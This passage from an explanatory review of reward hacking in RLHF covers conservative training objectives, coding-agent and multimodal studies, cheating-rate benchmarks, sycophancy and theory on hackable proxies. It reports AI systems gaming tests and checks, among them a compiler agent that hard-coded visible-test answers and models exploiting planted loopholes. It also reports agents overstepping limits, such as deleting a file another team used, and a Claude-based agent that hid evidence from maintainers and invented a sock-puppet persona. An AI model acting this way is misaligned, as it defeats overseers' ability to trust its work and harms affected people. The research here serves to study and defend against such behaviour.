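Training then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is now the size of the change that the developers want to guard against. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two responses each have an advantage of 0.5. The first is at distance 1 from the group's average representation, so Δ is 0.5 and the response keeps 80% of its advantage. The second is at distance 10, so Δ is 0.05 and the multiplier is −1, which means training makes the response less likely despite its high score. A response needs a larger advantage to be reinforced if its representation is farther from the average. In practice, developers choose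 what share of each batch to reverse, which was 40% in one experiment.

Ono and colleagues compared the finished policies' responses with human-written ones, using a larger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold standard. The table gives the policies' win rates. The earlier methods include an ensemble with a disagreement penalty.

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Best earlier method | SignCert-PO |
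|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO helped most where ordinary training went badly. With Pythia 1B, the gold reward from ordinary training peaked at about 100 nats and then fell, and even the peak was lower than SignCert-PO's final gold reward. Unlike the KL penalty in the 2022 experiment, SignCert-PO therefore did more than stop the policy early. It added almost no training time. On summaries with the smaller Qwen model, however, it did no better than ordinary training and clearly worse than the behaviour-supported method from the 2025 paper.

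SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues reduced the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. The method also cannot detect errors that the reward model makes confidently. If all the training data favor longer answers, a small change to the final layer will not reverse the advantage of a padded answer.

### What caution costs

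None of these objectives can distinguish an exploit from a real improvement that the data do not cover. If the rare response in the first example had really been one point better than the rest, the chi-squared penalty would still have limited it to 0.11%, and the policy would have missed nearly all the possible gain. Lowering β to about 0.00015 would let the response reach 69%, but an overrated response would then reach 69% too. Pessimistic guarantees have the same limitation, because they ensure a policy about as good as the best one the data cover, which may be far below the best one possible.

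How much this matters depends on what the policy has to learn. A chat model that already writes good answers may only need to give its better ones more often, and caution does little to prevent that. In Ono and colleagues' experiments on following instructions, ordinary reinforcement learning left both policies worse than they started, so the cautious policies gave up nothing by comparison. Caution is more limiting when the reference policy would almost never produce the best responses, such as long chains of reasoning on difficult problems. A program can check the answers to many of those problems, so developers can do without a learned reward. Caution and exploitation are both most harmful on difficult tasks that no program can check.

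With new labels, a conservative objective can delay real improvements by a few rounds instead of ruling them out. Suppose developers make each round's policy the reference policy for the next, keep β at 0.1 and collect fresh comparisons every time. The probability of a response that is truly one point better than the rest then rises from 0.01% to 0.11%, 1.2% and 13% over three rounds, and reaches 100% in the fourth. An overrated response begins to rise in the same way, but at 0.11% it appears about eleven times in ten thousand samples, often enough for people to notice it and correct the reward model. This only works as intended if every round ends with a sound policy. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, policies that continued from an overoptimised one often failed to recover, so developers may have to go back to an earlier version if a round goes too far.

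### Choosing where to stop

Every method in this section has a setting that controls how cautious it is, and the theory does not determine what value to use. The best β for χPO depends on how well the data cover the policy that developers hope to match, and developers do not know this coverage. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from the data. They give a fallback value that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, with a somewhat weaker guarantee. Ono and colleagues tuned every method they compared using the win rate on the gold model, so their results show what each method can achieve when developers can measure true quality.

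Developers can monitor some warning signs without gold labels, such as KL divergence, answer length, disagreement between reward models, and outliers in a reward model's internal representations. Wang and colleagues include such indicators among the ways to stop a run before it collapses. These signals can show that the policy is producing unfamiliar kinds of responses, but not whether those responses are better or worse. Developers may therefore lose real gains if they stop at the first warning, or stop too late if they wait for all of them.

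Developers can therefore stop cautiously without gold labels, but they need gold labels to find the peak. They may not need many. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from an even split takes about 800 comparisons, so checking ten saved versions of a policy would take about 8,000, a tiny fraction of the number Meta collected for Llama 2. Choosing among ten versions also gives a policy much less opportunity to exploit the labellers' mistakes than training on their judgements does. But the labels have to be more reliable than those used to train the reward model. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF than before. Evaluators like these, if asked to choose the stopping point, would have seen an improvement and let the training continue.

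## How exploits change as policies become more capable

Most of the policies in the experiments so far had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the models that companies deploy are far more capable. Greater capability could make exploitation worse, because a stronger policy can find exploits that a weaker one would miss, or it could make exploitation rarer, because a policy that can do a task properly gains less from exploiting the reward model. Gao and colleagues saw neither effect in 2022, when two sizes of policy reached their peak gold reward at about the same KL divergence, but studies from 2026 have found both.

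### Coding agents and the tests they can see

The main evidence that exploitation shrinks with capability comes from coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs over many steps. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave such agents 30 programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked the features in combination. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a hidden test might require all three in a single query. The written specification already demanded these combinations, so a sound program would pass both sets. The measure of exploitation is

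gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, passed more of the hidden tests, so the gaps between their visible and hidden pass rates were smaller. No model's average gap was zero, and even strong models had some large gaps. Claude Code running Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time of the experiment, had gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points.

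Longer programs also had larger gaps. For every tenfold increase in program size, the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points, although size explained only a fifth of the variation. Developers give stronger models longer tasks, so a model could exploit less than its predecessor on the same task and still exploit just as much in deployment.

Most of the gaps between visible and hidden test scores came from poorly structured programs. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written its features as separate pieces of code that could not share information. Deliberate exploits were rare, but one was extreme. An agent asked to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests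 and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The table replaced it because the search procedure kept whichever version passed more visible tests.

Both programs count as exploits, but a more capable model should be less likely to write the disjointed database and just as able to write the lookup table. Poor construction accounts for most of the gaps, so the trend in *SpecBench* mainly shows that stronger models write better programs.

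Better tests helped on only some tasks. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests for combinations of features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler rose by 25 points. They suggest that richer tests help when an agent already has the skill and lacks only the feedback.

### Larger policies trained on a poor reward

*SpecBench* tested existing models without training any. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads images and text, to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. Their crudest reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. A better one also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger Qwen model then judged which responses were exploits, and whether each response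 was better or worse than the one the trained model had given before reinforcement learning.

| Policy size | Exploits, crude reward | Exploits, better reward | Worse than before training, better reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

Larger policies exploited both rewards less. With the crude reward, nearly all the improvement came by 8 billion parameters, and quadrupling the size to 32 billion lowered the exploit rate by less than one point. Even at 32 billion parameters, training on the crude reward made 54.9% of responses worse. This is much higher than the 18.3% exploit rate because a response can lose quality without the judge classifying it as an exploit.

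Increasing model size helped even less when the reward was easier to exploit. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away a point for anything else. With the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO, the exploit rate stayed at 67% to 68% as models grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the share of harmless questions with worse answers rose from 79.5% to 86.1%. With another algorithm, DAPO, the exploit rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% over the same sizes.

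Adding more checks to the reward could also increase exploitation. When the reward gave credit for mentioning objects in the picture, and verified this only by matching keywords, exploitation rose by 2 to 3 points at every size. On questions about charts, where a language model checked the evidence instead, exploitation fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

All these rewards were fixed rules or automated checks. A reward model trained on human preferences has subtler errors than a bonus for refusing, so a policy may need more capability to exploit them.

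### Exploits that only larger policies find

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied exploits that require some capability. They trained coding models on competition problems, using tests with three deliberate loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, exit before a test could fail, or change the test configuration. The proxy reward was the share of these tests passed, and the gold reward came from a complete set of tests without the loopholes. A solution counted as a hack if it earned at least 0.8 of the proxy reward and less than 0.1 of the gold reward.

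With the same training budget, a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with a hack rate of 8%, one with 7 billion ended with 48%, and one with 14 billion ended with 65%.

Beigi and colleagues link this rise to three abilities: telling whether a solution is correct, predicting whether it will pass the tests, and identifying the loophole that explains any mismatch between the two. They measured these abilities by asking each model questions about a fixed set of hacked solutions and having two other language models grade the answers. The smallest model displayed all three abilities on 10% of the solutions, the middle one on 62% and the largest on 78%.

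In the largest model, the abilities emerged around steps 27, 47 and 103 of training, and frequent hacking began around step 164. The gold reward peaked at 0.49 near step 100, then fell to 0.12. At step 40, 82% of the model's comments on hacked solutions defended the solution as correct, but by step 200, 74% acknowledged that it was wrong.

The abilities also seem to contribute to the hacking. When Beigi and colleagues removed the patterns of internal activity associated with all three, the hack rate fell by 26 points, while accuracy on ordinary coding problems fell only from 61% to 59%.

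The team then repaired the reward partway through training, when the hack rate was about 40%. In three runs, they closed two loopholes and left one open. Within 60 steps, the model was using the remaining loophole in 49% to 61% of its solutions. In another run, they switched to the gold reward. Hacking fell to 3%, but the model could still explain the hacked solutions about as well as before. When the team restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, frequent hacking resumed within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Penalising cheating that developers detect can likewise leave subtler cheating in place.

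After a repair, a policy can therefore be better prepared to exploit the next flaw than a fresh policy would be. This is another reason to start each round from the reference policy, as Wolf and colleagues recommend, although doing so discards whatever else the policy has learned.

Three model sizes are too few to locate a threshold, and the smallest model might have found the loopholes with more training. It may also have scored badly on the questions because it explains things badly. Greater ability did not always lead to more hacking. An instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the three abilities most often, on 82% of the solutions, but its hack rate of 48% was lower than those of comparable models from two other families.

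### Why capability can push either way

The three studies measured different things, so their results can all be right.

| Study | What it measured | Who could find the exploit | Effect of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Hidden tests failed by finished agents | All models, mostly by writing disjointed code | Less exploitation |
| Yao and colleagues | Exploits after training on automated rewards | All models, by refusing | Usually less exploitation |
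| Beigi and colleagues | Use of planted loopholes after training on flawed tests | Mainly the larger models | More exploitation |

In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, one cause can produce all three patterns. After training, two responses with equal scores have the same relative probability as under the reference policy. If an honest solution and an exploit both earn full reward, the final share of exploits therefore depends on how often the reference policy produced each. The table uses invented figures for three policies on the same task. The last column assumes that β is 0.1 and that the honest solution earns 0.2 less than the exploit, perhaps because it fails a few tests.

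| Policy | Honest solutions at the start | Exploits at the start | Exploits after training, equal reward | Exploits after training, exploit earns 0.2 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Middling | 10% | 5% | 33% | 79% |
| Strong | 60% | 5% | 8% | 38% |

As policies become more capable, exploitation rises while they are learning to find the exploit, then falls as they become able to do the task. Beigi and colleagues' models would be moving from the first row to the second. In the other two studies, even weak models could find the exploit, so greater capability mostly helped models solve the task honestly.

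If this account is right, a policy exploits the reward model most on tasks at the edge of its ability. Developers have good reason to train on those tasks, because a policy learns little from problems it always or never solves. They may therefore replace easy tasks with harder ones as the policy improves, which would keep it training at that edge however capable it becomes.

### How often current agents cheat

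In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing its own tests of leading models. The reward hacking test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate among 20 models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%.

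Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The estimates are rough (Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but the differences between the best and worst models are far too large to be due to chance.

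These rates show that some very capable agents rarely cheat on such tasks, so high capability doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. They don't show that capability reduces cheating, because the models also differ in how their developers trained them. Britain's AI Security Institute studied cheating in cybersecurity tests, counting any action that went beyond the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute's conclusion that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape this behaviour alongside capability. Reinforcement learning can also increase cheating. It raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9% on the multi-step tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tested 13 leading models.

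The tracker provides even less information about reward models, because it records the behaviour of finished agents and does not examine the rewards that trained them. A low rate could result from a better reward model, but also from more tasks with checkable answers, closed loopholes in the training environments, or separate training not to cheat. The scenarios also do not measure the padding, flattery and false confidence that reward models tend to overrate, so an agent could have a rate near zero and still have learned all three.

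A model's cheating rate also depends heavily on the test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one coding test. Deliberate exploits were rare across the agents Zhao and colleagues tested, which included the same model running in Claude Code. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* found older models so sensitive to small changes in prompt wording that it calls such evaluations noisy and easy to game.

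The detection method also affects the result. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark in which coding agents can edit the test files or hard-code the expected answers, found that a language model judge caught clear cases very well and that hidden tests added little. In *SpecBench*, by contrast, hidden tests were essential, because a disjointed program contains no suspicious act for a judge to notice. AISI used an automated monitor that may miss some cheating, so it treats its counts as lower bounds.

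Most of these tests also run one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and the rate reached 94% when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A model's low cheating rate when tested alone may therefore not predict how often it cheats in a team.

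### When people reward the wrong answer

In all these tests, someone could eventually establish that the agent had cheated. But RLHF is most useful for tasks where nobody can look up the right answer. On such tasks, the policy can exploit the human labelers. More capable policies can write more convincing answers, while labelers have the same few minutes to judge them.

Experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues in 2024 show why a better reward model cannot solve this. Their evaluators accepted far more of the policy's wrong answers after RLHF than before, so the policy could gain approval for a wrong answer through presentation alone. A reward model that predicted these evaluators perfectly would reward that presentation, and so would an ensemble of such models. More labels collected from the same people in the same way would only make the prediction more accurate. The team also tried to catch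 the misleading answers with a technique that detects deliberately planted deception from a model's internal activity, but it didn't work on these policies, whose training was not intended to produce deception.

OpenAI met a related problem in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

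OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward encouraged sycophancy.

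Offline evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users in the trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such behavioural concerns as grounds for blocking a release.

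Users who gave a thumbs-up to a flattering answer probably did like it at the time, so a reward model that predicted their ratings more accurately would not have fixed the problem. OpenAI had to give more weight to other judgements, including those of testers who asked whether the answer was good for the user. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the evaluators wanted correct answers but failed to recognise them. More time or better tools could have helped those evaluators, but not users who wanted agreement.

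More capable agents can also put pressure on people directly. Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, reports that in an AISI evaluation, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software project. When the maintainers stood in its way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done and created a second persona, which posed as a user of the software and argued that the request was reasonable. A policy with these skills could use them on anyone whose approval counts as reward, though the maintainers in this case were not labelling data for RLHF.

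### Helping people to judge

When evaluators lack the time or knowledge to find errors, another model might find them. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) by training a model to critique code. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the model caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless. But it reported some bugs that did not exist, which could mislead an evaluator. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms.

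In a debate, an evaluator hears criticism of both sides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question about a passage that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote the passage, and a program confirmed which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

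That last result is the opposite of what happened to Wen and colleagues' evaluators. This is probably because each of those evaluators heard only the policy's case, so skill in arguing helped the policy whether or not its answer was right. In a debate, an opponent with the same skill can quote the sentence that proves the answer wrong.

Neither experiment trained a policy at length on judgements from people who had this help. The critic is also a language model, and a policy might learn to make errors that it misses, just as policies learned to deceive the reasoning judges described earlier. Quotations also provide firm evidence in a debate about a passage, but there is nothing comparable in a debate about whether advice was wise or a story was moving.

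### How long better graders will be enough

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF at OpenAI and recently joined the company's board, expects fixing reward hacks and improving graders to help only for the next few generations of models. Patel (2026) summarises his position in *Paul Christiano*, an interview from November 2026. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything.

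Those few generations may not last long. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He hopes AI systems will work out a better method while helping to build their successors.

Field reports that at a lecture in Toronto the same month, Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a temporary fix, because it trains a model to score well rather than to help people. Hinton added that producing answers people like does not ensure that a system pursues the goals they intended. Scoring well and helping people lead to much the same behaviour as long as graders can recognise bad work. Once the policy can produce bad work that no grader recognises, training rewards it for doing so.

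The best evidence for a more hopeful view is that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the most capable agents of late 2026, cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. This suggests that greater capability does not inevitably bring more exploitation. AISI's conclusion about alignment training also suggests that developers can influence this behaviour. But these results fit Christiano's forecast too, since he expects graders to keep improving models for now. The results also come from scenarios in which testers could recognise cheating, and any exploits they could not recognise would have counted as good behaviour.

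A stronger reply is that graders can improve along with policies. If every new model also serves as a critic or debater, people only have to follow an argument about the weakest point of a superhuman answer, which should be much easier than checking the whole answer unaided. Khan and colleagues' result supports this, because their judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

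For that to work with superintelligence, exposing a flaw must remain easier than hiding one, even when the policy is far more capable than the person judging. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judges' only handicap was that they had not read the passage, and a single quotation they understood at once could make up for that. A judge who can't understand the subject would have a harder time, because they might not understand the sentence that exposes the error.

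## Whether any reward model can be proof against exploitation

Every reward model described so far had errors that some policy could exploit. Experiments can't show that a better one would have them too, but two theoretical arguments suggest that it would. One is about how two rewards rank policies, and the other is about rewards that leave out part of what people value.

### Rewards that disagree about some pair of policies

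Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Writing J for a policy's average reward, this means that some policies π and π′ satisfy

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if no change in policy that raises the proxy reward can lower the true one. A reward that gives every policy the same value is always unhackable, but it is trivial because a policy can learn nothing from it.

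Unhackable proxies are rare because a policy's average reward is linear in its probabilities. The average reward J(π) is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all responses y. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the policy gives A with probability p. Its average reward is r(B) + p · (r(A) − r(B)), which changes at a constant rate as p grows. If A is truly better, any proxy that scores A above B ranks all the policies correctly, even if it misjudges the size of the gap between the two rewards.

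With three responses, a proxy can rank them all correctly and still be exploitable. Suppose the true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy's scores are 1, 0.6 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle response has a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0.6. A policy that gives the best response 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time earns 0.55 on both. The first policy therefore has the higher proxy reward, although its true reward is lower.

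The two rewards disagree because the middle response is worth as much as a 50% chance of the best response under the true reward, but a 60% chance under the proxy. Suppose one policy always gives the middle response, and another gives the best response with a probability between 50% and 60% and the worst response otherwise. The true reward ranks the second policy higher, while the proxy ranks the first higher. To avoid such disagreements, the percentages have to match for every response, so the proxy has to equal the true reward multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant.

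Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for policies that make sequences of decisions. It applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning at least one policy together with every sufficiently small variation of it. On such a set, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. The set of all stochastic policies qualifies. The set of policies that score close to the best possible also qualifies, so ignoring bad policies doesn't help. So does the set of policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, provided the reference policy gives every response a non-zero probability. A KL limit can therefore reduce the damage from a hackable proxy, but it can't make the proxy unhackable.

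### Short lists of policies

The result changes when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse combination strictly above a better one. If the proxy rewards only the attic, however, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms, which makes it hackable.

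They also state a theorem that any finite set with at least two distinct policies has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which is mainly about errors in simulated environments, adds that the theorem holds only if the policies do not all lie on one line, as they do when there are only two responses. If three policies give response A 0%, 50% and 100% of the time, every proxy either keeps their order, reverses it or ties all three. When the policies are not all on one line, a proxy can tie two of them and still distinguish others, and the original proof works.

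A neural network stores its parameters with limited precision and can therefore represent only finitely many policies, so the more hopeful theorem formally applies to language models. But the theorem establishes only that a suitable proxy exists, and finding it would require knowing how the true reward ranks an astronomical number of policies. The result is more useful when there are few policies to compare. A developer who uses a proxy to choose among ten saved versions of a policy needs it to rank only those ten correctly.

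### Hackable does not mean hacked

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because a single pair of misordered policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never compare them. In the example with three responses, a policy that maximises the proxy reward always gives the response with the highest true reward.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a second proof of the theorem, which shows why optimising a hackable proxy can still improve the true reward. If the gradients of the proxy and true rewards point in different directions at some policy, a small change to that policy can raise one reward and lower the other. But an optimiser follows the proxy's gradient. If the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees, a small enough step along the proxy's gradient raises both rewards.

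Some errors in a reward model can even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified policy that learns from exact gradients on one prompt. Such a policy can stall for a very long time on a mediocre response it already gives often. If the proxy wrongly gives that response a low score, the policy moves on to better ones sooner. Errors on responses that score below the policy's initial average are usually harmless, because the policy rarely learns to produce them.

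Shang and colleagues also prove that an error on a sufficiently rare response has almost no effect during a training run of a given length. The longer the run, the rarer the response has to be, and the required probability falls exponentially with training time. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which the best policy under a KL penalty gave an overrated one-in-ten-thousand response 69% of the time, because that figure describes the end point of unlimited training.

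The theorem rules out a proxy that is safe under every kind of optimisation, but it does not bound the loss from a particular training run. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deploying it.

### Qualities that the reward leaves out

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts a result from economics. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when employers pay for measurable results, workers shift effort away from tasks that are hard to measure.

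In Wang and Huang's model, a response has N qualities, but the evaluation covers only K of them. The policy has a limited amount of effort, such as computation, to divide among all N, and each quality brings diminishing returns. If people give quality i the weight wᵢ, the policy behaves as if its weight were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a covered quality, and

(1 − λ)wᵢ for an uncovered one.

Here rᵢ is the weight that the evaluation gives the quality. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the policy's behaviour that evaluation drives. The rest follows what people want.

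The proof compares the policy's division of effort with the ideal one. When effort is divided in the best way for a given set of weights, moving a little of it from one quality to another gains nothing. The policy gives each uncovered quality 1 − λ times the weight people give it, and reduces the weights of covered qualities less or not at all. If an uncovered quality still received its ideal effort, every other quality would receive at least its ideal effort and the covered ones would receive more, which would exceed the budget. Every uncovered quality therefore receives less than its ideal effort.

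Suppose, for example, that there are two qualities, clarity and accuracy, and the evaluation covers only clarity. People give each quality a weight of 1, the evaluation gives clarity a weight of 1, and λ is 0.5. The policy's weights are then 1 for clarity and 0.5 for accuracy. The policy has 100 units of effort, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The policy therefore does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of its weights, with 80 units on clarity and 20 on accuracy. The total value to people is √80 + √20 = 13.4, about 5% less than the 14.1 that an even split would give.

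Adding a third quality, openness about uncertainty, produces a small arms race. The evaluation ignores both this quality and accuracy, and the policy now spends 67 units of effort on clarity and 17 on each of the other two. If developers extend the evaluation to accuracy, the policy spends 44 units each on clarity and accuracy and 11 on openness about uncertainty. The change is worthwhile because it raises total value from 16.3 to 16.7, out of a possible 17.3. But it reduces the effort spent on openness about uncertainty, much as Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty made a policy's answers more confident and less accurate.

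### What the effort argument leaves open

A policy can fall short of the ideal division of effort and still be better than it was before training. Suppose the reference policy in the example with two qualities spent 10 units on clarity and 90 on accuracy, for a total value of 12.6. Training that moves it to 80 and 20 raises the value to 13.4, even though accuracy now gets less than its ideal share. If λ is 0.9 instead, the policy spends only about one unit on accuracy and the value falls to 10.9, lower than before training. Wang and Huang's theorem holds in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether RLHF has improved the policy.

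The difference depends on λ, which is fixed in the model. A theory of overoptimisation would have to explain how λ grows with optimisation and how much a KL penalty can limit that growth.

The proof also requires that some qualities have no effect on the score, which is a stronger assumption than the one Wang and Huang state. They assume only that the evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does, and they count a single score as one dimension. But a reward model that adds clarity and accuracy together also outputs a single score, and training on it would produce the ideal even split. If the reward model underrated accuracy by 20% instead of ignoring it, the loss in the example would fall from 5% of the ideal value to 0.14%.

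The important thing is therefore how much the weight a reward model gives each quality differs from the weight people give it. Wang and Huang propose an index for this, which divides the policy's weight on each quality by people's weight. Developers can estimate a reward model's weights from its gradients before deployment, but they would have to get people's weights from surveys or experts, and they can only ask about qualities they have thought of.

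### Whether more tools make exploitation worse

The second theorem is about agents with many tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to evaluate, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Wang and Huang assume that a fixed share of the pairs of tools also add a quality, such as whether the agent passes the output of a search correctly to a spreadsheet. If every pair adds one, 10 tools produce at least 55 qualities and 100 tools produce at least 5,050.

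If developers can evaluate only a fixed number of qualities per tool, the share of qualities they cover approaches zero as the number of tools grows. The same happens whenever the number of qualities they can evaluate grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang consider this the normal case. They argue that each new tool takes about the same work to connect, but more work than the last to test with all the existing tools.

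The further conclusion that exploitation becomes more severe without bound does not follow. Its proof relies on the first theorem to show that distortion grows as coverage falls, but that theorem shows only that some distortion exists. The table extends the square-root example, with λ at 0.5, equal weights for all qualities and an evaluation that covers five qualities per tool. The last two columns give the loss as a share of the ideal value.

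| Tools | Qualities | Share covered | Loss if each covered quality has a reward weight of 1 | Loss if the reward weights add up to the number of qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10% | 3.5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

In the fourth column, the evaluation affects a shrinking share of the policy's effort, so most of it follows people's weights and the relative loss eventually falls. In the last column, the evaluation's total influence grows in step with the number of qualities but concentrates on a few of them, and the loss keeps growing. Falling coverage can therefore be harmless or very damaging, depending on how strongly the policy responds to the qualities that developers still evaluate. The count also treats all interactions between tools as equally important. If only a few matter, developers can test those first.

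To help settle this, Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring the qualities that nobody evaluates. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will gain more from making their work hard to evaluate than from improving it, but they have only a partial argument for this.

### Correlation with the true reward

A more modest goal is a policy that does no worse than a known alternative. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that comparing a system's results with the best possible outcome cannot show whether the system is beneficial or harmful. They instead compare an agent's results with what would happen if nobody deployed it. To measure how bad a harmful outcome is, they add a second benchmark, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. In their grid example,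 the first benchmark is about 7.8 and the second is 0, so an outcome worth 7.0 is harmful but only about a tenth of the way from the first to the second.

For RLHF, the natural comparison is with the reference policy, and *Correlated Proxies* uses it to define reward hacking. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward across the reference policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short journey times while cars drove as people do. Automated cars trained with reinforcement learning then learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely.

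This definition leads to a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation, let D be the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy introduced with the conservative objectives, and measure both rewards in standard deviations across the reference policy's responses. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · D)) / ρ.

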